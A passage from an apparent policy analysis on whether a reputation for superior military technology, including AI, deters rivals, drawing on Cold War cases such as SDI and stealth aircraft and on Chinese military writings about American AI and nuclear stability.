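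The evidence for this is indirect, consisting of where the submarines went, what the spies could have reported, and Soviet military writing that implied more than it stated. CNA's *Soviet Submarine Plans Hidden in Plain Sight* describes how analysts worked out the bastion plan from such writing and met resistance when they warned the government. In CIMSEC's *Brad Dismukes on the Soviet Navy and Attacking Ballistic Missile Nuclear Submarines*, Dismukes estimates that American intelligence recognized the change about eight years late. A government that hopes to influence a rival with its technology may not notice for years that the rival has adapted.

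Guarding the bastions occupied Soviet warships that could otherwise have attacked convoys in the Atlantic. But Dismukes says the Soviet Navy never planned to attack the convoys, so the West can't claim to have deterred the attack that its war plans assumed. *Out of the Blue* (Ward 2024) likewise finds that Western analysts wrongly judged a Soviet naval build-up to be aggressive.

By the 1980s, the US Navy was much more open about its anti-submarine capabilities. Its Maritime Strategy explicitly targeted Soviet missile submarines to put pressure on the Kremlin in a crisis or early in a war, according to Ford and Rosenberg's *The Naval Intelligence Underpinnings of Reagan's Maritime Strategy*. Cote's *The Third Battle* calls the years from 1960 to 1980 the "happy time" of American anti-submarine warfare and the 1980s a period of "acoustic parity", so the Navy advertised its advantage most openly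 as that advantage was shrinking. Green and Long find that American behavior in this case fits their account of when states reveal secret capabilities. No crisis in the 1980s tested whether the threat would have restrained Moscow.

### Stealth aircraft

Stealth aircraft, often cited as a precedent for later American offset strategies, reflect so little radar energy that air defenses struggle to find them. The Soviet Union learned of the research about a year after the first studies began, when the magazine *Aviation Week* reported on it in June 1975. In August 1980, during an election campaign, Secretary of Defense Harold Brown announced a technology that "alters the military balance significantly". The first stealth attack aircraft, the F-117, entered service in 1983, but the Pentagon kept its existence secret until November 1988. The Soviet Union therefore knew for years that the technology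 was real, but not how many aircraft used it or how well they worked.

The clearest Soviet response was to spend more on air defense. Mahnken, drawing on the historian Peter Westwick, reports that after the F-117's deployment the Soviet military raised its air-defense budget by 8 percent a year, which would add up to 47 percent over five years. American planners had hoped for this, since they wanted Moscow to spend on defending its own territory instead of threatening other countries. But some of the increase would probably have happened without stealth aircraft. The Soviet Union had always spent heavily on air defense, including more than it spent on nuclear weapons between 1945 and the early 1960s, and in the 1980s it also faced American cruise missiles and the low-flying B-1 bomber.

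Adolf Tolkachev, an engineer at a Soviet radar design bureau, spied for the United States from 1977 to 1985. In 1984 the CIA judged that any Soviet stealth program was still at a very early stage, and an intelligence estimate the next year predicted that Soviet air defenses would remain vulnerable to stealth for at least a decade. These reports are good evidence that the American lead was real and that the Soviet Union had not yet imitated the technology, but they don't show that Soviet leaders had wanted to attack anyone and changed their minds.

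The Soviet response to an earlier American bomber program shows that a rival can spend heavily on the wrong weapons. The Soviet Union developed the MiG-25 interceptor and the SA-5 missile to shoot down fast, high-flying American aircraft, most of which the United States never deployed. The bombers it did deploy flew low, where both weapons were poorly suited to attacking them. The Soviet Union also built the Tu-160, a bomber that outwardly resembled the B-1. The wasted spending helped the United States in a long competition, but it still produced weapons meant to shoot down American aircraft.

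### The Strategic Defense Initiative

In March 1983, President Reagan announced a program to defend the United States against ballistic missiles, partly with lasers and other weapons in space. The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars", never produced a working defense. Its supporters still credit it with persuading Soviet leaders that they could not keep up.

The Soviet side of this story is unusually well documented, because Vitalii Kataev, a senior adviser on the defense industry to the Communist Party's Central Committee, kept official papers and notes. Podvig, in *Did Star Wars Help End the Cold War?*, uses them to reconstruct what the Soviet leadership did:

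| When | What the Soviet leadership did | Kind of response |
|---|---|---|
| 1983–84 | Denounced the program and proposed a ban on space weapons, but hardly considered SDI in planning its own forces | Diplomacy, mostly a continuation of earlier efforts |
| July 1985 | Approved two large research programs on missile defense and space weapons | Imitation |
| October 1986 to July 1987 | Ordered and then approved plans for defeating an American shield cheaply | Countermeasures |
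| 1987 | Stopped demanding limits on SDI as the price of a treaty on intermediate-range missiles | Negotiation |

The Soviet effort to match SDI was less substantial than it looked. A Soviet commission under the physicist Evgeny Velikhov had concluded that even prototypes of laser and particle-beam weapons were unlikely before about 2000. The defense industry pushed for a matching effort anyway, because SDI gave it a reason to ask for money. Most of the projects in the 1985 programs were older ones relabeled, and few got beyond paper. An exception was Skif-DM, a test craft for a laser weapon in orbit. By early 1987 it had become a diplomatic embarrassment, because Moscow was asking Washington to keep weapons out of space. The Soviet government canceled the craft's weapon experiments, and a software error kept it from reaching orbit that May.

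Soviet engineers proposed simpler countermeasures, such as rockets that burned for a shorter time, giving American weapons less time to hit them, and missiles that rotated so that a laser could not keep heating one spot. They also studied a version of a heavy missile with eight second stages, which would have given the defense many more targets early in the flight. Soviet leaders treated these as plans to use if arms control failed, and never carried them out. But Podvig argues that the plans gave them enough confidence to pursue arms reductions, and that the talks advanced because Moscow had stopped fearing SDI.

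The dates fit this explanation only loosely. Gorbachev separated SDI from the talks on intermediate-range missiles early in 1987, several months before the leadership approved the countermeasures. Westwick (2008) also finds in *The strategic offense initiative?* that Moscow kept linking SDI to the talks on long-range weapons until 1989. He thinks domestic politics account for much of the delay, since Gorbachev had to keep the security establishment on his side until he had replaced enough of its leaders.

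Westwick also shows that Soviet officials feared a use of SDI that American officials saw little value in. While Americans debated whether SDI could stop missiles, Soviet officials worried that lasers in orbit might strike targets on the ground without warning. Gorbachev wrote to Reagan in June 1985 that the United States was really developing an offensive weapon. In March 1986, physicists advising the State Department judged that such weapons were feasible but much less useful than nuclear ones, so American officials saw no need to negotiate limits on them. Reagan assured Gorbachev that attacking the ground was not SDI's purpose, but the Soviets refused to take his word for it.

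Some testimony supports the view that SDI impressed Soviet leaders. Anatoly Dobrynin, the Soviet ambassador in Washington, recalled their conviction that "the great technical potential of the United States had scored again", and Mahnken adds that the program drew attention to how far the Soviet Union lagged in computers. Gerold Yonas, SDI's first chief scientist, has always felt that the program played some role in ending the Cold War, according to the Potomac Institute's *It's Laboratory or Goodbye*. Podvig's documents are consistent with Soviet leaders having feared SDI. In March 1986 Gorbachev asked his advisers, "Maybe we shouldn't be so afraid of SDI?" But the documents make it unlikely that this fear produced the Soviet concessions. Podvig finds no sign that Moscow ever considered trading its missiles for limits on SDI, or that the program noticeably increased Soviet military spending.

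The Soviet Union had other reasons to settle. Its economy was failing, though Trachtenberg's *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics* describes disagreement among scholars about how far that pressure explains Gorbachev's change of course. The United States also bargained well. *Negotiating Primacy* (2025) argues that the 1991 treaty on long-range nuclear weapons reflected Washington's idea of a stable nuclear balance rather than a compromise with Moscow's. That is stronger evidence of negotiation on American terms than anything in the SDI documents, but it is evidence of skill in defining "stability" rather than of a reputation for technology.

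SDI did not discourage Soviet missile building either. In 1990, Soviet designers tested a gliding warhead meant to evade defenses in response. Russia tested it again in 2004, after both SDI and the Soviet Union had ended, as an answer to newer American systems.

#### The rigged test

The United States tried to create a false reputation for missile defense during the Homing Overlay Experiment, a series of four tests in 1983 and 1984. If an interceptor narrowly missed its target, the testers planned to blow up the target so that Soviet observers would think it had been hit. In 1993, former officials told a newspaper that the successful fourth test had been rigged for the same purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*.

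Congress's investigators largely rejected the story. According to the GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994), the deception plan covered only the first two tests and did not affect their results, and the Pentagon dropped it before the third. In the fourth test, in June 1984, the interceptor did hit and destroy the target, although the Pentagon had made the target easier for a heat sensor to detect and had not told Congress. Mahnken writes that the first interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work. He says the plan was abandoned partly because its discovery would have damaged the American reputation for technology that it was supposed to improve.

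The faked hits never took place, so they can't have frightened Moscow. The real hit might have, but it came about a year before Soviet planners began to take SDI seriously. A better example of an undeserved reputation comes from the US Army in Europe, which had a nuclear demolition charge and a small nuclear launcher called the Davy Crockett. American exercises showed that both were almost useless, yet the Soviets became convinced that they were highly effective, according to IDA, a defense research institute. A country can therefore overrate a rival's technology, though this belief was never tested in a war.

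### The Gulf War and China

In early 1991, an American-led coalition bombed Iraq's forces for about six weeks, then drove them out of Kuwait in 100 hours of ground fighting. Stealth aircraft and precision-guided weapons were central to the air campaign. Chinese officers watched an army much like their own collapse. Iraq's army was large, relied on tanks and used many Soviet-designed weapons, as well as some made in China. Unlike Soviet analysts of SDI, the Chinese officers could judge American technology by how it performed in a war.

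In January 1993, the party leader Jiang Zemin gave the Chinese military new strategic guidelines to prepare for local wars under high-technology conditions. A 2004 revision put information systems at the center, and the latest goal is intelligentization. Historians rely on published speeches, military textbooks and the weapons China bought. They have nothing like Kataev's papers, so they can show that the war changed what the military prepared for, but not what Chinese leaders said in private about their chances against the United States.

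China imitated much of what it saw, building precision missiles, satellites and joint command networks. It also looked for ways to defeat an American force. Iraq had let the coalition build up its forces in the region for more than five months before the war began. Chinese missiles can now threaten the bases and ships that such a buildup would need. Mahnken notes that China's test ranges contain realistic mock-ups of American air and naval bases in Japan, and that in 2015 China paraded a ballistic missile designed to hit ships.

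The war also exposed a weakness, as coalition aircraft flew about 1,500 sorties against Iraq's Scud missile launchers without a confirmed kill of a mobile one. Some analysts have cited this as evidence that China's truck-mounted nuclear missiles would survive an American attack. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* calls the comparison misleading. The United States had not mapped Iraq's launch sites and hiding places beforehand, and Iraqi crews communicated by courier and landline, so there was little to intercept. China's heavier launchers may be easier to find, and its crews would probably have to use radios. A military that judges the safety of its own missiles by the Scud hunt could therefore be overconfident. One display of technology can lead a rival to overestimate some American abilities and underestimate others.

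China also had other reasons to modernize its military. It had already begun preparing for smaller wars in 1985, and its military budget started rising fast in 1989. The collapse of the Soviet Union removed the main threat on China's northern border and made Russia willing to sell it advanced aircraft. In 1996, the United States sent two aircraft carrier groups toward Taiwan during a crisis, and in 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, which Washington called a mistake. Rapid economic growth paid for the modernization. Without the Gulf War, China would probably still have modernized, perhaps later and with different priorities.

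China lacked the ships to invade Taiwan in the 1990s, so the absence of an invasion doesn't show that American technology deterred it. China fired missiles into the sea near the island in 1995 and 1996, only a few years after the United States had displayed its advanced weapons in the 1991 Gulf War. The aircraft carriers that the United States sent in response may have kept the crisis from growing, but no public Chinese record shows that Beijing had planned to go further.

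### Limits of the comparison with AI

The evidence for each kind of response is uneven:

| Supposed leader and technology | Rival refrained from attack | Rival built countermeasures | Rival negotiated | Rival imitated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet missiles after Sputnik | No evidence | Yes, such as bombers on alert | Talks on Berlin, link uncertain | Yes, a much larger missile force |
| American submarine tracking | No evidence | Yes, the bastions | No evidence | Not the main response |
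| American stealth aircraft | No evidence | Yes, more air defense | No evidence | Little by the mid-1980s |
| SDI | No evidence | Yes, mostly as plans | Yes, but SDI's role is disputed | Briefly, and mostly on paper |
| American weapons in the Gulf War | Unclear | Yes | No evidence | Yes, for decades |

The lack of evidence for restraint doesn't prove that these reputations deterred no one. Ordering new missiles produces budgets, blueprints and factories that historians can study, but a leader who considers a war and drops the idea may leave no record. Historians also tend to study technologies that became famous, often because a rival reacted visibly, so a technology that quietly discouraged an attack, or that rivals ignored, is much less likely to become a case study. These five cases therefore probably exaggerate how often rivals arm in response, and they can't show how often reputations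 deter.

Nuclear weapons make restraint even harder to explain. The National Security Archive describes a 1968 Soviet Defense Ministry study which found that Moscow could not win a nuclear war even if it struck first. A government that believed this had a strong reason for caution before stealth aircraft existed. Lebow and Stein's *Deterrence and the Cold War* examines the dispute over whether the nuclear arsenal itself restrained the Soviet Union. Scholars haven't settled that question, so they have little hope of isolating the smaller effect of submarine tracking or SDI.

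Most of these technologies were also physical, so a rival could count or test them, which is much harder with software. Countries might therefore overestimate or underestimate a rival's AI for much longer than Americans believed in the missile gap.

Leads in military hardware could also last a long time. The F-117 had been in service for 16 years when Serbian forces first shot one down, in 1999, and reportedly gave pieces of it to Russia. By contrast, a rival can copy many of a released AI model's abilities within months. If states often responded to new hardware by imitating it, even when that took decades, they should imitate AI at least as often, because copying it is faster and cheaper.

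The Cold War may also be a poor guide to China for an economic reason. Mahnken, who favors using disclosures to make rivals waste money, points out that the Soviet economy was a fraction of the size of America's, so the United States could win an arms competition even where each Soviet countermeasure cost less than the American weapon it was meant to defeat. He doubts that this would work against China, which can afford a much larger build-up in response to an American disclosure than the Soviet Union could.

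## What Chinese and American officials and analysts write about each other's AI

Podvig could reconstruct how Soviet leaders viewed SDI because an insider had kept the papers. Researchers have no such papers from the Chinese government, but Chinese officers, engineers and academics have published hundreds of articles on military AI, many of which discuss the United States. These articles are the most direct evidence available on how a rival sees American AI.

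### What published articles can and cannot show

If many Chinese authors write that American AI threatens China's nuclear missiles, that belief clearly circulates among people who advise the armed forces or design their equipment. Their articles also show what they want China to do about it, but not what Xi Jinping believes or what his generals tell him in private.

Authors also have reasons to write things they only half believe. A laboratory seeking funding benefits from reporting that the Americans are far ahead. A military newspaper may exaggerate Chinese progress to encourage the troops, or American aggression to justify a build-up. An officer who concluded that American AI had made an invasion of Taiwan hopeless would be unwise to say so in print, so American AI could be deterring China with little evidence of it in these journals. Authors are most believable when they write against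 their own interest, as when an AI specialist warns that the technology isn't ready.

Official plans are not obviously better evidence, since skeptics dismiss Beijing's public statements as "cheap talk". *Chinese Perspectives on AI and Future Military Capabilities*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, therefore looks at what people closer to the daily work have written.

Press accounts also need to be read with care. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Some Things You Need to Know About that New York Times Article* criticizes an earlier newspaper report on Chinese nuclear writings. The newspaper report cited a scholarly study, but that study had found little evidence that China was abandoning assured retaliation, its strategy of relying on being able to hit back after a nuclear attack.

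### Catching up with the United States

Zeng's *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* covers 140 Chinese articles from 1988 to 2022, every one in China's largest academic database with both "intelligent" and "military" in its title. Ninety mention the United States, which is named more often than all other countries combined. The earliest, from 1988, already contained a call for China to "have some sense of urgency" about American decision-support software. Few articles on the subject appeared between then and 2015.

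An American attempt to deter adversaries helped revive it. In late 2014, Defense Secretary Chuck Hagel introduced the Third Offset Strategy at the Reagan Defense Forum in California. American planners regarded nuclear weapons as the first offset, and precision weapons and stealth as the second. The third would use AI and autonomous machines to preserve the American lead over China and Russia.

Chinese authors largely understood this. Some wrote that the United States wanted AI to speed up combat and so strengthen its conventional deterrence, others that it wanted to keep its advantage over its two main rivals. They broadly agreed that China had to rethink its strategy. Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned defense company, wrote in 2017 that the Americans were trying to widen the gap and that "being backward means being under the control of others", and concluded that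 China "urgently needs to catch up". Wang's employer would have built some of the equipment, which is a reason to discount the urgency, but almost all of the 140 articles reach the same conclusion.

AlphaGo, a civilian program made by Google DeepMind, also did a good deal to raise the American military's reputation. In 2016 it beat one of the world's best players of the board game Go, and the most cited and downloaded of the 140 articles is about what it could mean for war. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defense University, who co-wrote that article, argued elsewhere that AI differs from earlier kinds of modernization. An army can catch up in tanks by buying new ones. In AI, Hu wrote, "once we can't catch up, we may never catch up", because a war may come first.

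China also imitated American policy. The White House published two AI plans in 2016, which many Chinese strategists took as a sign that AI was becoming a national strategy. In July 2017, China's State Council issued its own plan, and foreign analysts noticed considerable similarities to the American plans in its goals and even its policy details.

The sample overrepresents enthusiasts, since people who write articles about military AI tend to think it matters. 50 of the 140 articles don't mention the United States, so fear of America can't be the only reason for Chinese interest. But the writers who discuss the Third Offset Strategy did believe in the American lead, which is the first condition for deterrence, and they recommended arming in response. That doesn't rule out deterrence, because a government can hold back while it arms. Hu's reasoning would support such caution, although Hu used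 it to argue for speed.

CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks* reviews 59 articles from 2020 to 2022. The writers see AI as a rare chance for China to catch up with the United States or overtake it. Many also worry that China is still behind, and they list the obstacles: insecure networks, communications that might fail in an intense war, poor military data, weak sensors, and loose testing standards. Some worry that commanders can't trust AI and that it might hit friendly troops, kill civilians or start a war by mistake. These complaints carry some weight because the writers work in or near the programs they criticize, though someone who complains about sensors may also be asking for better ones.

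*The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, examines more than 100 articles published from January 2024 to July 2025 in 16 journals and newspapers connected with the Chinese armed forces. By then, Chinese military authors were mostly writing about how to use AI. Their main subject is the kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to hitting it. AI would combine data from land, sea, air and space, coordinate groups of machines, and shorten the time between steps. Their second subject is logistics. One professor at a military university hoped for a "new generational gap" with the armed forces of developed countries, this time presumably in China's favor.

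Wang and colleagues found little discussion of escalation, loss of control over AI or the spread of weapons of mass destruction, and suggest that the Chinese military may be overlooking these risks. But the earlier CSET studies and studies of Chinese nuclear specialists found writers who worried about escalation. The findings may differ because different kinds of specialists write for different journals. For example, an engineer explaining how to pass data from a satellite to a missile battery has little reason to discuss nuclear war.

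### Requests to buy equipment

Articles cost little to write, whereas a purchase request commits at least some money. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examines more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024, focusing on those for command, communications, surveillance and targeting.

Many of the requests target perceived American strengths. The military wanted AI to detect American ships and submarines, and ways to counter American satellites. It also wanted software to make up for weaknesses it sees in its own officers. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

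Chinese planners therefore believe in some American advantages strongly enough to pay for countermeasures. But those advantages are in submarines, ships and satellites, and the planners want AI to help counter them, so the requests are weak evidence that American AI impresses anyone. Most have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they are for experiments, and none is for a major weapons system. The data set also leaves out everything classified, and even a complete one couldn't show a decision not to attack.

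Some of the software would scan news, social media and commercial data to predict political events. Probasco and colleagues expect this to complicate deterrence. An American announcement meant for Chinese leaders might reach them as one input to a model's forecast, and the Americans who wrote it would not know how much it had affected the forecast.

### Whether Chinese authors overrate AI

Chinese authors could overestimate how good American AI is, or how much AI in general matters in war.

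There is good evidence for the first, at least in the 58 articles from 2016 to 2020 that CSET studied. The articles tended to credit the United States with more military AI than open sources supported, sometimes because they relied on outdated or inaccurate projections of American spending and forces. CSET compares this to the missile gap. The articles expressed fears that American AI would overwhelm Chinese air defenses, expose command systems to attack and leave China less time to respond. Their examples included an anti-ship missile with some AI guidance, programs that find and exploit software flaws, and software for training and decision support. They also frequently cited the perceived American lead as a reason for China to accelerate its own research. The United States apparently spent nothing to acquire this inflated reputation, and one of its effects was to help Chinese engineers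 argue for funding.

The second mistake is harder to establish. Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese colonel, reviewed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the PLA Daily, the Chinese military's newspaper, published in 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi 2025), he counts 132 that discuss military AI. In 40 of these, the writers expect AI to help with decisions, and in 27 they expect it to help with unmanned weapons. A few writers speculate that AI will eventually plan whole campaigns, or that only AI will be able to defeat AI. Some earlier predictions were wilder. According to *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, from the Washington think tank CSBA, one theorist expected Star Wars to "become a reality", although CSBA adds that such writings are not authoritative.

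Yet writers in the PLA Daily also acknowledge the risks, including biased or poisoned data, weapons that escape control, unintended first strikes, and wars that move faster than politicians can follow. One points out that chatbots give random answers about military matters missing from their training data. Takagi concludes that the Chinese military is betting on AI despite knowing these risks. It believes that first-class armies design new kinds of war while second-class armies respond to them, and that many of today's problems will disappear once war changes, much as the car rid London of its horse manure. He compares this thinking to that of 1920s theorists who expected bombing alone to win wars.

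A few authors oppose betting on AI. Li Hao and Du Yanbo, whom Zeng quotes, warned in 2022 that reforms based on "maximized imagination" would harm the armed forces and that AI might bring "inefficiency, confusion, and disorder". Official language is also cautious. The PLA Daily has long promised that AI will not replace commanders, though Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that this promise can be kept. Outsiders can't settle the question by observing the forces, since Nouwens (2025), in *AI and the PLA’s New Revolution in Military Affairs*, considers it impossible to measure accurately how much the Chinese military uses AI.

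Overrating AI can either strengthen or weaken deterrence. A Chinese leader who thinks AI decides wars will take an American lead in AI more seriously than one who judges military strength by the number of ships. But if he came to believe that China had taken the lead, he would become bolder than the facts justify.

### Fear for the missiles

Chinese analysts who write about American AI worry most about its implications for nuclear weapons. On November 23, 2026, Chris Buckley of The New York Times reported on more than 100 recent Chinese studies. According to Stanciuc's (2026) summary, *China's military fears US AI could help find its nuclear missiles*, military researchers fear that AI will help American forces detect, track and strike Chinese missiles faster, which would threaten China's second-strike capability. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University wrote to the newspaper that these risks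 weigh heavily in Beijing. His statement is the closest the evidence comes to showing the leadership's views.

Two researchers at the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research institute, wrote that AI could let the United States cut its nuclear decision-making from the usual 15 to 30 minutes to "90 seconds or less". This is a forecast of how quickly Americans could decide, not of how long China would have to respond, which depends mainly on how long missiles take to arrive. Within a week, the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan's *بكين تدق ناقوس الخطر.. «خوارزميات» واشنطن تزلزل الردع النووي* (2026) presented the 90 seconds as the time left for decisions in nuclear crises generally. Retelling of this kind can strengthen a country's reputation for military AI even if its capabilities have not changed.

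A faster American decision would still matter against missiles on trucks. In Geist and Lohn's example, a submarine fires a warhead from ten minutes away. If the Americans need 15 minutes to decide after finding a launcher, it has 25 minutes to drive away before the warhead lands. If they need 90 seconds, it has 11.5 minutes. If the truck can leave in any direction, the area it could reach shrinks to about a fifth (11.5² / 25² ≈ 0.21), and the attacker needs far fewer warheads to cover it. This assumes that the Americans can find the truck and that a president would decide to start a nuclear war within 90 seconds.

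China worried about American sensors long before it worried about American AI. Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States* explains that China once protected its small nuclear arsenal by keeping its size secret, so that no attacker could be sure of having destroyed all of it. As American detection improved, secrecy was no longer enough, and China put missiles on trucks and submarines. AI could now make those easier to find. Yuan's *China and AI-Military Integration* (2026) reports the same fear in Chinese academic journals, along with the fear that AI will improve American missile defenses, which would have to stop only the missiles that survived an American first strike.

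The Jamestown Foundation's *Experts See Risk and Reward to Integrating AI in Nuclear Weapons* cites a study from the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies that predicts China will respond to American AI with missiles that are more mobile and better at penetrating defenses. It also describes Chinese specialists who recommend backup networks and infrastructure whose layout is harder for hackers to map. These specialists worry about hacking and believe that two American presidents have already used cyberattacks against North Korea's nuclear program.

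Some Chinese specialists doubt that the threat is serious. They argue that drones with ordinary explosives can't break a reinforced silo and that most lack the range to reach one. They also say that launchers can hide in mountain caves and that nobody could deploy enough underwater drones to watch the open ocean. A reader in Beijing could find experts who support either view, just as participants in RAND's 2017 workshops were divided.

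China has meanwhile enlarged its nuclear forces. According to Stanciuc, it has about 620 warheads and is forecast to have 1,000 by 2030, while the United States and Russia each deploy about 1,800. China has built about 320 silos in its northern deserts and in July tested a long-range missile from a submarine. AI does not explain all of this. Anyone with satellite pictures can find a silo, so fear of better detection is a poor explanation for building them, though silos do force an attacker to use up warheads.

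Building more warheads is also an expensive way to offset better targeting. Suppose, for illustration, that an American first strike could destroy 90 percent of China's 620 warheads, leaving 62. If China had 1,000 warheads, the strike would have to destroy just under 94 percent to leave the same number. The extra 380 warheads would offset an improvement of less than four percentage points in American targeting.

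Launching sooner costs less but is more dangerous. According to Al Bayan, researchers at the Academy of Military Science think China's leaders must choose between launching on warning of an attack and risking the whole arsenal. The Pentagon believes China already has radars and satellites that would let it fire back before the first American warhead exploded. Chinese optimism about AI adds to the danger created by fear of American AI. Jamestown Foundation's *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture* finds that Chinese experts hope AI can tell real alarms from false ones. It warns that this hope, and an interest in merging data from different sensors, could weaken the practice of confirming an attack with two independent kinds of sensor. In 2026, however, two Chinese military institutes warned that hasty use of AI in command systems could magnify false data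 in a crisis.

### The responses sorted

The studies differ in what they cover, but the responses they report fall into a pattern:

| Chinese writing studied | Restraint | Catching up | Hiding or enlarging forces | Seeking talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 140 articles, 1988–2022 | Rare warnings against adopting AI hastily | Nearly all | None reported | None reported |
| 58 articles, 2016–2020 | Concern about escalation | Yes, with the gap as justification | None reported | None reported |
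| 59 articles, 2020–2022 | Misgivings about untrustworthy AI | Yes, or overtaking | None reported | None reported |
| 100+ articles, 2024–2025 | Little | Yes, mainly faster kill chains | None reported | None reported |
| 9,000+ purchase requests, 2023–2024 | Could not appear | Yes, against ships, submarines and satellites | Better security at bases | Could not appear |
| 100+ studies in the New York Times review | A warning about AI in command systems | AI to help missiles evade defenses | Launching on warning as an option | None reported |
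| Nuclear specialists in the first Jamestown survey | Some doubt the threat | AI for early warning | More mobile missiles, backup networks | None reported |

The restraint in the second column concerns China's own use of AI. None of the studies cites a Chinese author arguing that China should put off a war because American AI is better. Chinese officers are limited in what they can safely publish, so the absence of this argument is only slight evidence against deterrence. The evidence for arming is much stronger, because many authors recommend it and the purchase requests and new missiles show that China is doing it.

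Calls for talks come mostly from the foreign researchers who studied the articles, but some Chinese experts take part in unofficial dialogues. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes one whose members imagined an AI system interfering with a nuclear command network, leaving either government minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. They urged both governments to prepare for this. Chinese officials have been less eager. In 2024 the Carnegie Endowment described them as increasingly clear that the two countries should stabilize their political relationship before taking up nuclear issues. When Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen in November 2026, their joint statement supported more dialogue on nuclear risks, but according to Al Bayan the announced results included nothing on AI in nuclear arsenals.

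### Russian views

Much less is available on how Russians see American military AI. *Disrupting Deterrence* (Mazarr, Rhoades and colleagues, 2022) covers Russian and Chinese views of deterrence and of eight new technologies. The RAND team finished its research in September 2020, before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. It concluded that a single technology rarely if ever decides whether deterrence fails, and that combinations of technologies are more dangerous. It thought new technology posed a realistic threat to American deterrence mainly over Taiwan and in the South China Sea, which both involve China rather than Russia. It also advised the US Air Force to make studying rivals' beliefs a higher priority than studying the technology.

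The only other evidence comes from Geist and Lohn, who cite Russia's nuclear-armed undersea drone and its return to large missiles in silos. That evidence predates most of the AI in question.

### American reactions to Chinese targeting networks

In December 2026, Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Armed Services and Intelligence Committees, spoke at the Reagan forum, where Hagel had announced the Third Offset Strategy twelve years earlier. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, quotes Rounds as saying that China had built its own version of the Joint Fires Network, an American project to link sensors and weapons, and was adding AI at "a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Such a network could guide missiles to American aircraft carriers thousands of miles from China.

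Rounds credited mutually assured destruction with keeping the peace for 70 years and said, "I don't want to change that". But he also thought that AI in these networks had brought the two countries close to a point where war could start much more quickly. Belief in China's progress made him value the existing balance and doubt how long it would last, but he did not conclude that the United States should give way to China or strike first.

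Others on the panel were more concerned with competition. Horacio Rozanski runs Booz Allen, a defense contractor that sells AI to the government. He said that the advanced Nvidia chips then at the center of a smuggling scandal were the kind a military would use in such a network, which is an argument for keeping them out of China. Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the Pacific, said he was surprised by the "brazenness" of a Chinese test of what the United States believes to be an anti-missile weapon in space.

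Rounds was surprised even though he has access to secret intelligence. The network can't have deterred American officials while they underestimated it. Now that they know more, American analysts recommend much the same things as Chinese analysts. Probasco and colleagues want the United States to invest in hiding from Chinese sensors, deceiving them and surviving an attack. They also want it to buy new technology faster and keep its restrictions on chip exports. They recommend a dialogue on the responsible use of decision software, but don't expect binding commitments.

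CSET had given more restrained advice based on the 58 articles. It wanted American commanders to consider carefully whether to build certain systems, such as one that would track China's mobile launchers by itself. It admitted that nobody knows whether China would hold back in return. But it too wanted to preserve the American advantage, by limiting the Chinese military's access to data, skilled people and chips.

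Some American politicians want talks for a different reason. Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, called in November for "permanent, serious" dialogue with China. He argued that the Chinese Communist Party doesn't want rogue AI agents hacking its systems any more than Americans want them hacking theirs (DiMolfetta and Robles, 2026, *'Permanent, serious' dialogue needed with China on AI*). Because the danger is to both countries, his argument would be the same whichever of them was ahead.

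Zeng lists American executives and former officials who said between 2019 and 2021 that China was winning the AI race or had already won it. In the same years, Chinese authors wrote that China had to catch up. Zeng argues that American fears of falling behind helped lead to the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports, while Chinese fears led to more military research.

If both governments really thought this way, the immediate danger of war might be smaller than in the earlier example, where the two sides' estimates of their chances of winning added up to 115 percent. If each gave itself a 40 percent chance, the total would be 80 percent, and both would have reason to be careful in a crisis and to spend heavily before the next one. But an author who writes that his country is behind in AI may still think it would win a war.

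## Recent wars and attacks involving states known for military AI

Recent wars can show what the adversaries involved did when they had to choose between attacking and holding back, which articles by Chinese officers cannot. Israel and the United States have both publicized their military AI and have since been at war. For each war, one can ask whether the opponent believed that Israel or the United States had better military AI, whether it held back, and what else might explain its choices.

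### What an attack or a quiet year can show

Suppose an adversary has a 4 percent chance of attacking in any given year, and that a believed AI lead either halves this to 2 percent or has no effect. An analyst who starts out thinking the two possibilities equally likely should revise that opinion as follows:

| What happens | Chance if the lead halves the risk | Chance if it has no effect | Belief afterward that it halves the risk |
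|---|---|---|---|
| Five years without an attack | 90% | 82% | 53% |
| Twenty years without an attack | 67% | 44% | 60% |
| An attack in a given year | 2% | 4% | 33% |

Five years without an attack hardly change the analyst's estimate, because they were likely whether or not a lead in military AI halves the risk of attack. The analyst would need more than a century of peace to be 90 percent confident that it does. An attack is stronger evidence, but it still leaves a one-in-three chance that the lead halves the risk. It refutes only the claim that such a lead always deters, since the same adversary may have held back in other years or from doing something worse.

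The cases here also overrepresent failures of deterrence, because wars that leaders decided against seldom make the news. An adversary's private papers can be better evidence about deterrence than many additional years of peace, and some papers from Hamas, the Palestinian movement that governed Gaza, are public.

### Israel and Hamas

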